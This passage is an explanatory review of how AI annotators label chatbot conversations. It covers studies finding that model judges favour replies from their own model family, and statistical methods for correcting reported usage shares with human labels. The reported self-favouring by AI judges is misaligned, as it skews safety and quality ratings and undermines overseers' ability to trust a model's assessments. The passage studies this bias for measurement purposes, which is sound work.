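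*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) found that models were modestly lenient toward replies from their own family of models. The researchers gave chatbots 500 prompts involving risks to children, such as an adult seeking help to win a child's trust, or a teenager who had become dependent on the chatbot. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rated the replies from 1 (safe) to 5, and a rating of 1.7 or more counted as "unacceptable".

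The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to 7,489 of these verdicts. Like the formula above, it estimates each judge's strictness and each chatbot's failure rate, but in terms of odds. When the judge and chatbot came from the same family, the odds of an "unacceptable" verdict were about 30% lower (a coefficient of −0.35). If unrelated judges would reject 10% of a chatbot's replies, a judge from its own family would reject about 7.3%.

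This is probably the most relevant result for usage figures, because the judges made a yes-or-no decision about a chatbot's conduct. However, it is an average across three judges, so the leniency may come from all of them or just one. The leniency hardly changed how the chatbots compared, because the differences between them were far larger. The full panel rejected 7% of Claude Opus 4.6's replies and 58% of GPT-5.4's.

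### Choosing the better answer

Own-family preference is stronger when models rank answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answer 620 medical questions that doctors had asked in their work. Each model then scored all eight answers to every question and ranked them from best to worst, without being told which model had written each one.

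Judges ranked their own family's answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families ranked the same answers. For a judge's own answers alone, the difference from all the other judges was 1.22 places. All eight judges favoured themselves by this measure, but not by the others:

| Judge | Places higher than other judges ranked its answers | Points above other judges' scores (0 to 5 scale) | Rival answers it ranked below its own |
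|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

GPT-5.6 Terra seems harsh on its own answers in its scores but biased toward them in its rankings. A strict judge can show both patterns if it gives its own answers low scores and its rivals' answers even lower ones. A judge's leniency doesn't affect its rankings, because every judge has to assign the same eight places. The last column reflects both bias and the quality of the answers. Opus 5 ranked its own answers above nearly all the others, but they also took first place in 69.3% of all the judges' rankings.

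An annotator is often a different model from the same family as the chatbot, so it matters whether models also favor other models in their family. Ansari and colleagues caution that their family figure can't settle this, because it includes each judge's ranking of its own answers. But if both averages cover the same rankings, they imply that judges ranked answers from the other model in their family about 1.2 places higher than judges from other families did. That preference would be almost as strong as the preference for their own answers.

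Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers does little to prevent this preference, since revealing them weakened it slightly, by 0.09 places. The preference was only about half as large, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, when the models judged simulated doctor-patient consultations, which are closer to chat logs than single answers are.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how models judge replies from other models in their own family. The judges came from four older open families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5), and none judged its own replies. In 9,312 comparisons between two replies, judges supported replies from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than other judges did.

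Awuni and colleagues also show that the wrong comparison can give a misleading estimate of bias. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for other families would give Qwen a bias of 16 points and Yi almost no bias, but that measure mostly tracks which family writes better replies (a correlation of 0.95). When they compared different judges on the same replies, Qwen and Yi both had a bias of 7.6 points.

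Judges may prefer their own family's replies partly because the text is more familiar to them. On average, each word or word fragment was about twice as predictable to judges in their own family's replies as in other families' replies. Adjusting for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't claim that predictability causes the preference, because a quality that the judge favors could also make a reply more predictable.

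Comparing models' preferences with people's can help rule out real differences in quality as the reason a model favors its own family. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had people and 12 models compare 2,205 pairs of replies in seven languages. They matched judges with related chatbots in 12 pairings, and nine showed own-family preference. This preference was clearest for overall quality and for naturalness (how human a reply seems).

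### Why the results differ

How much freedom a judge has probably explains much of the difference. A judge that checks whether a reply names a crisis line has less room to apply its own preferences than one that decides which reply is better. In Rein and colleagues' study, models showed no material bias when they checked replies against criteria, but often preferred their own inadequate replies when they could choose freely.

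However, scoring criteria don't always reduce this bias. When Ansari and colleagues removed the criteria for 100 of the questions, judges still preferred their own answers by 1.26 places, about the same as before. The criteria were broad, such as "clinical utility", and judges didn't have to follow them when ranking answers. But Ansari and colleagues cite earlier work by Pombal and colleagues, who found that models favoured themselves even with objective yes-or-no criteria.

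Rankings can also make a small preference look large. Five of the eight medical models had average ranks between 3.37 and 4.62, so their answers were often close in quality. A judge with a slight preference for its own style could rank its own answer several places higher even if it scored that answer only slightly higher.

Some judges may also be right about their own family's answers while the others are wrong. Comparing judges on the same reply keeps its quality constant but doesn't show what that quality is. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review, so their figures show only that the models disagree. Awuni and colleagues adjusted for human preferences on part of their data, and the family effect hardly changed. But their two annotators agreed on only about two-thirds of the pairs, so this check was fairly noisy.

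### What carries over to usage figures

None of the six studies measured own-family bias in labels for a conversation's topic or purpose. The best reason to expect little such bias is that these labels don't rate how good the reply is.

A model could still mislabel messages because it interprets them the same way as a chatbot from its own family. Suppose ChatGPT treats a lonely person's message as a request for advice and answers with five tips for meeting people. If GPT-5-mini reads that answer before labeling the person's next message, it may also treat that message as a request for advice and label it Practical Guidance. A model from another family might have chosen personal reflection. OpenAI's test could easily have missed such errors because its human annotators relied on a model's summary.

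Labels for success, refusal and harm need more caution. A company that keeps the same annotator can still compare tasks or follow a trend, as long as the annotator's leniency stays roughly constant. If it replaces the annotator and the chatbot at the same time, it can't tell whether the chatbot improved or the new annotator is more lenient. If Anthropic reports Claude's success rate as judged by Claude, and OpenAI reports ChatGPT's as judged by GPT-5, the difference between the two figures means very little.

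Using an annotator from an unrelated family would remove favouritism. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella took a similar precaution in their four-country study by not letting any model grade its own labels. But an unrelated annotator has its own leniency, so a company that switches may replace one error with another. The company would learn more by having both annotators label the same few thousand conversations, including some from other companies' chatbots.

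### A test with chat logs

To measure own-family bias in usage labels, researchers could have models from several families label the same chat logs. WildChat alone isn't enough, because OpenAI's models wrote all its replies. LMSYS-Chat-1M covers 25 chatbots, but people may have asked them different things.

A cleaner design would send 5,000 opening messages from WildChat to each of four chatbots, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a fourth company. Models from the first three companies would then label all 20,000 conversations without being told which chatbot had replied. They would label both the request (its topic and whether it was harmful) and the reply (whether it refused, completed the task or caused harm). Since none of the annotators come from the fourth company, its replies would show how lenient each annotator is toward chatbots outside its own family.

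Each message would appear with four different replies, so its topic should be the same every time. If GPT-5-mini labeled more messages as personal reflection when Claude had replied than when ChatGPT had, and the other annotators did not, the reply must have influenced GPT-5-mini's topic labels. For labels about conduct, the researchers would calculate the own-family remainder. Five thousand conversations per chatbot should be enough to detect an effect as large as the one in CAREBench, which would lower a 10% rejection rate to 7.3%.

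People would also need to label a random sample, because a remaining difference between annotators shows that they disagree but not which of them is wrong. An unrelated model could then rewrite some of the replies in its own style without changing their content. If the difference disappeared, the annotators had probably been responding to familiar wording, while a shared blind spot or shared standards would be more likely if it stayed.

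## Correcting a reported share with human labels

A company can estimate how often the model errs by having people label some of the same chats, then use that estimate to remove much of the bias from a published share. The arithmetic is easy, but rare categories need many human labels, and those labels have to come from the right chats.

### Solving for the true share

The reported share depends on the true share, the sensitivity and the specificity, so a company that knows the reported share and both rates can work backwards:

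true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The annotator in the earlier example finds 70% of companionship chats, correctly excludes 99% of the others and reports a share of 2.38%. The formula gives 0.0138 / 0.69, or 2%. If the specificity were 98%, it would give 0.0038 / 0.68, or about 0.6%. If the specificity were below about 97.6%, the result would be negative, which is a sign that the rates are wrong for these chats. One percentage point of specificity matters this much because most of the correction for a small category is subtracting false positives.

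A test with 149 messages, the size of OpenAI's, is too small to distinguish a specificity of 98% from one of 99%. It would include about three companionship messages and 146 others. If the model wrongly labelled two of the 146 as companionship, the result would hardly favour either figure, because the chance of exactly two errors is 25% at a specificity of 99% and 23% at 98%. The result would be compatible with any specificity from about 95% to 99.8%, and therefore with a true share from zero to about 3%. The range for the share also assumes that the sensitivity is known to be 70%, but the test would have only about three messages from which to estimate it.

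*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a margin of error for the corrected share that accounts for uncertainty from both the model-labelled and the human-labelled data. Labelling more chats with the model reduces only the uncertainty from the model-labelled data. With a million model labels, the corrected 2% would have a margin of about 0.3 percentage points if there were 10,000 human labels, and about 1.1 points if there were 1,000.

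### Reading more of the chats that matter

Random sampling is inefficient for studying a rare category. Of 1,000 random chats, the annotator in the example would label only about 24 as companionship. The company could instead have people read 130 chats with that label and 870 without it, then weight each group's results by its share of all chats. This would make the margin of error about a fifth smaller than the best use of 1,000 random chats would.

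Estimating the model's sensitivity, the share of true cases it labels, requires weighting each group of chats by how common it is. If people read 200 chats with the companionship label and 200 without it, they will find about 118 true cases in the first group and perhaps one in the second. Without weights, the model seems to have found 99% of the true cases. But chats without the label are about 41 times as common as chats with it, so the one missed case should count about 41 times as much as each case the model found, and the real sensitivity is closer to 70%.

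Extra refused chats are worth reading for the same reason. If an annotator refuses 3% of chats, a random sample of 1,000 will include only about 30 refusals.

### Several categories at once

With more than two categories, the confusion matrix replaces the two error rates. Each column of this invented example shows where the model puts messages that truly belong to one category:

| Model's label | Truly guidance | Truly information | Truly something else |
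|---|---|---|---|
| Practical Guidance | 90% | 20% | 2% |
| Seeking Information | 5% | 75% | 1% |
| Something else | 5% | 5% | 97% |

If the true shares were 25% guidance, 29% information and 46% something else, the model's reported shares would be 29.2%, 23.5% and 47.3%. Each reported share is a weighted sum of the three true ones, so the company can solve three equations for the three true shares. These reported shares are close to the ones OpenAI published for ChatGPT, so errors of this size would be enough to reverse the order of ChatGPT's two largest topics.

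Lee and colleagues tested this correction on simulated data, with 1,000 items in six ordered categories and a judge biased towards the middle ones. One middle category actually contained 250 items. The judge put 312 there on average, and the correction, based on 200 items with known labels, reduced that to 265. The corrected counts varied much more from run to run than the uncorrected ones.

The number of error rates to estimate grows with the square of the number of categories. OpenAI's seven broad topics need a table of 49 cells, which leaves about three test messages per cell, and its 24 categories need 576 cells. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare categories to keep the estimates stable. That is sensible for a general overview, but it would combine companionship and role play, the categories people most want to check, with other categories.

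### Combining a few human labels with many model labels

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to correct a model's reported share without separately estimating sensitivity and specificity. The method measures how much higher or lower the model's share is than the share from human labels in a small random sample, then subtracts that difference from the model's share in the full data.

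Suppose a model labels 2.38% of 100,000 chats as companionship. People and the model then each label another 1,000 random chats. People find 26 companionship chats. The model finds 18 of those 26 and wrongly adds 11 others, for a total of 29. It has over-counted by three in 1,000, or 0.3 percentage points, so the corrected share is 2.38% − 0.3%, or about 2.1%.

The model labeled 2.9% of the sample as companionship but only 2.38% of the larger set, which suggests that the sample happened to contain unusually many such chats. The method uses this information, which the company would have ignored if it had published the human figure of 2.6%.

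*PPI++* (2023) adds a setting, λ, for how much to rely on the model:

corrected share = human share in sample + λ × (model share in full data − model share in sample)

With λ at 0, the company uses only the human labels, and with λ at 1, it gets the original method. The data determine the best value, which here is about 0.6. If the true share is 2%, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Estimated share | Margin of error (points) |
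|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.6% | ±1.0 |
| Inverse formula | 1.8% | ±1.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.1% | ±0.9 |
| Tuned version (λ = 0.6) | 2.3% | ±0.8 |

All four ranges include the true share, but none is narrow. The tuned version makes 1,000 human labels about as informative as 1,700 would be alone. With a better annotator (90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity), they would be as informative as more than 6,000 alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the inverse formula in large samples if the human-labelled items are a random subset of the data.

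### When some chats are likelier to be read

Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, allows the company to read some kinds of chats more often than others. It has four steps:

1. The company sets the probability that people will read each chat, such as 10% for chats with a sensitive label and 1% for the rest, and draws the sample.
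2. A simple statistical model learns to predict the human label from the language model's label and other information, such as the chat's language. For each chat, it learns only from human labels on other parts of the data.
3. Every chat gets its predicted value. If people have read the chat, the company also adds the prediction's error, divided by the probability of reading it.
4. The average of these values is the corrected share.

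Suppose four of ten similar chats are about companionship, and each of the ten has a predicted value of 0.3. People read one chat, and each has a 10% chance of being the one read. If that chat is about companionship, its value becomes 0.3 + 0.7 / 0.1 = 7.3, and the ten chats average 1.0. If it isn't, its value becomes 0.3 − 0.3 / 0.1 = −2.7, and they average zero. The first result happens 40% of the time, so the estimate averages 0.4, which is the true share. Any other prediction would give the same average. Over thousands of chats, the large individual errors mostly cancel out.

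The method works however biased the model is, but only if the company knows each chat's probability of being read and none of the probabilities is zero. If nobody may read refused chats, for example, the method can't correct the model's errors on them.

Egami and colleagues tested the method on estimating category shares, using 100 human labels per dataset. In a toxicity dataset, the open model flan-ul2 was off by 34.8 percentage points, and the correction removed essentially all of that bias. The corrected estimate's typical error was 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone, so model labels this inaccurate added almost nothing to the human ones. In a misinformation dataset, where the model labelled 78% of the texts correctly, the correction had a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone.

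### Twenty-one remedies tested

Baumann and colleagues found that model labels often lead to wrong conclusions, and they tested 21 ways to prevent this with human labels. They varied how they chose the texts for people to label, whether they used the human labels alone or combined them with the model's, whether they corrected the combination, and how they picked the model.

With 100 human labels and no model labels, about 10% of comparisons with no real difference gave a false positive. Adding the human labels to a large set of model labels without correcting for bias raised that rate to between 30% and 38%, because a few hundred correct labels hardly change the result when mixed with thousands of biased ones.

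Design-based supervised learning and a related method, confidence-driven inference, both greatly reduced the false positives. Confidence-driven inference, which asks people to label the texts the model is most likely to get wrong, reached the intended 5% rate with 100 human labels. But the corrections missed real differences more often than the uncorrected combination did, by up to 60 percentage points. Using 1,000 human labels alone gave the lowest overall risk of a wrong conclusion, about 20%.

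This seems to conflict with *PPI++*, which reports that its tuned method is essentially never worse than human labels alone. But Baumann and colleagues tested other corrections. The theory is also most reliable for large samples, and a correction estimated from 100 labels is noisy.

The success of 100 human labels is a good reason not to trust a large uncorrected dataset, but it doesn't mean that 100 labels are enough for a usage report. Small samples rarely show a significant difference, which protects against false positives but also hides real changes. A company that wants to publish a share, not just test for a difference, would find about two companionship chats among 100, too few to estimate the share precisely.

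### Error rates from the wrong chats

All these methods work best with human labels from the population the company wants to measure. But Chatterji and colleagues never saw the ChatGPT messages they studied, so they measured the model's errors on WildChat, where people use chatbots quite differently.

Correcting a reported share with error rates measured on a different dataset can make it less accurate. Suppose the true share of a category in a company's chats is 2%, and the company reports 2.38%. The annotator's specificity is 99% on those chats but 98% on WildChat. Correcting the reported share with the WildChat rate gives 0.6%, which increases the error from about 0.4 percentage points to 1.4.

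*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two groups' results with the same error rates can reverse the comparison between them. Model judges marked exam answers from two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for Gemma's answers and 1.38 for Qwen's, where 1 is no better than guessing. A correction that used the same error rates for both models ranked the wrong one higher, with high confidence. A company could make the same mistake by applying last year's error rates to this year's chats, or one chatbot's rates to another's.

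Fiedler recommends measuring error rates separately in each group before assuming that the groups share them. A company studying chatbot usage therefore can't confirm that WildChat's error rates apply to its own traffic without having people label some of that traffic, which it was trying to avoid.

### Ways to get labels for private chats

A company could ask users for permission to read their chats. This respects privacy, but people who confide in a chatbot may be less willing to agree. Suppose 30% of ordinary chats come with permission, but only 10% of companionship chats do. If companionship chats are really 2% of the total, they will be about 0.7% of the chats people can read, so even perfect human labels would give the wrong answer. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) report that when the chance of a label being missing depends on what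 the label would have been, every method they tested is biased, including using human labels alone.

The inverse formula can do better here. With the same 70% sensitivity and 99% specificity, it would still give 2%, while prediction-powered inference would give about 1.6%. Lee and colleagues explain that the inverse formula requires both groups to have the same error rates, but not the same shares. The error rates may differ too, because people might share their mildest companionship chats, which could be harder or easier to recognize than the rest.

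A small authorized team could instead read a random sample of real chats under strict rules. This is the best option statistically, and Anthropic's reviewers have already read real conversations to check Clio. If its privacy rules allow, the company could keep the labelled chats and run each new annotator on them, though it would need new ones as usage changes. The labels would not cover deleted chats or users who had opted out, unless the sample included them. They would also contain human mistakes; people agreed only moderately on topics in OpenAI's test. A correction can only make the model's figures match human labels.

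Using models from several companies as annotators avoids the privacy problem, and disagreements between them can show which categories are doubtful. Agreement is less informative, because models often make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. If the correlation were the same for every pair, averaging all ten would reduce random error only about as much as averaging three or four independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate models, even those from different companies, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more shared errors among accurate models. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find shared mistakes.

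Publishing the number of chats the model refused to label takes little effort, and nobody has to read the chats. This number shows how much the unlabelled chats could change a share, but not how many of the assigned labels are wrong.

Even a review team would struggle to correct the reported share of the rarest categories. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and notes that the rarity of such conversations makes them hard to measure. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about one such message. Reviewers could read mostly flagged messages to learn how many are false alarms, but they would still need a very large sample of unflagged messages to estimate how many the model had missed.
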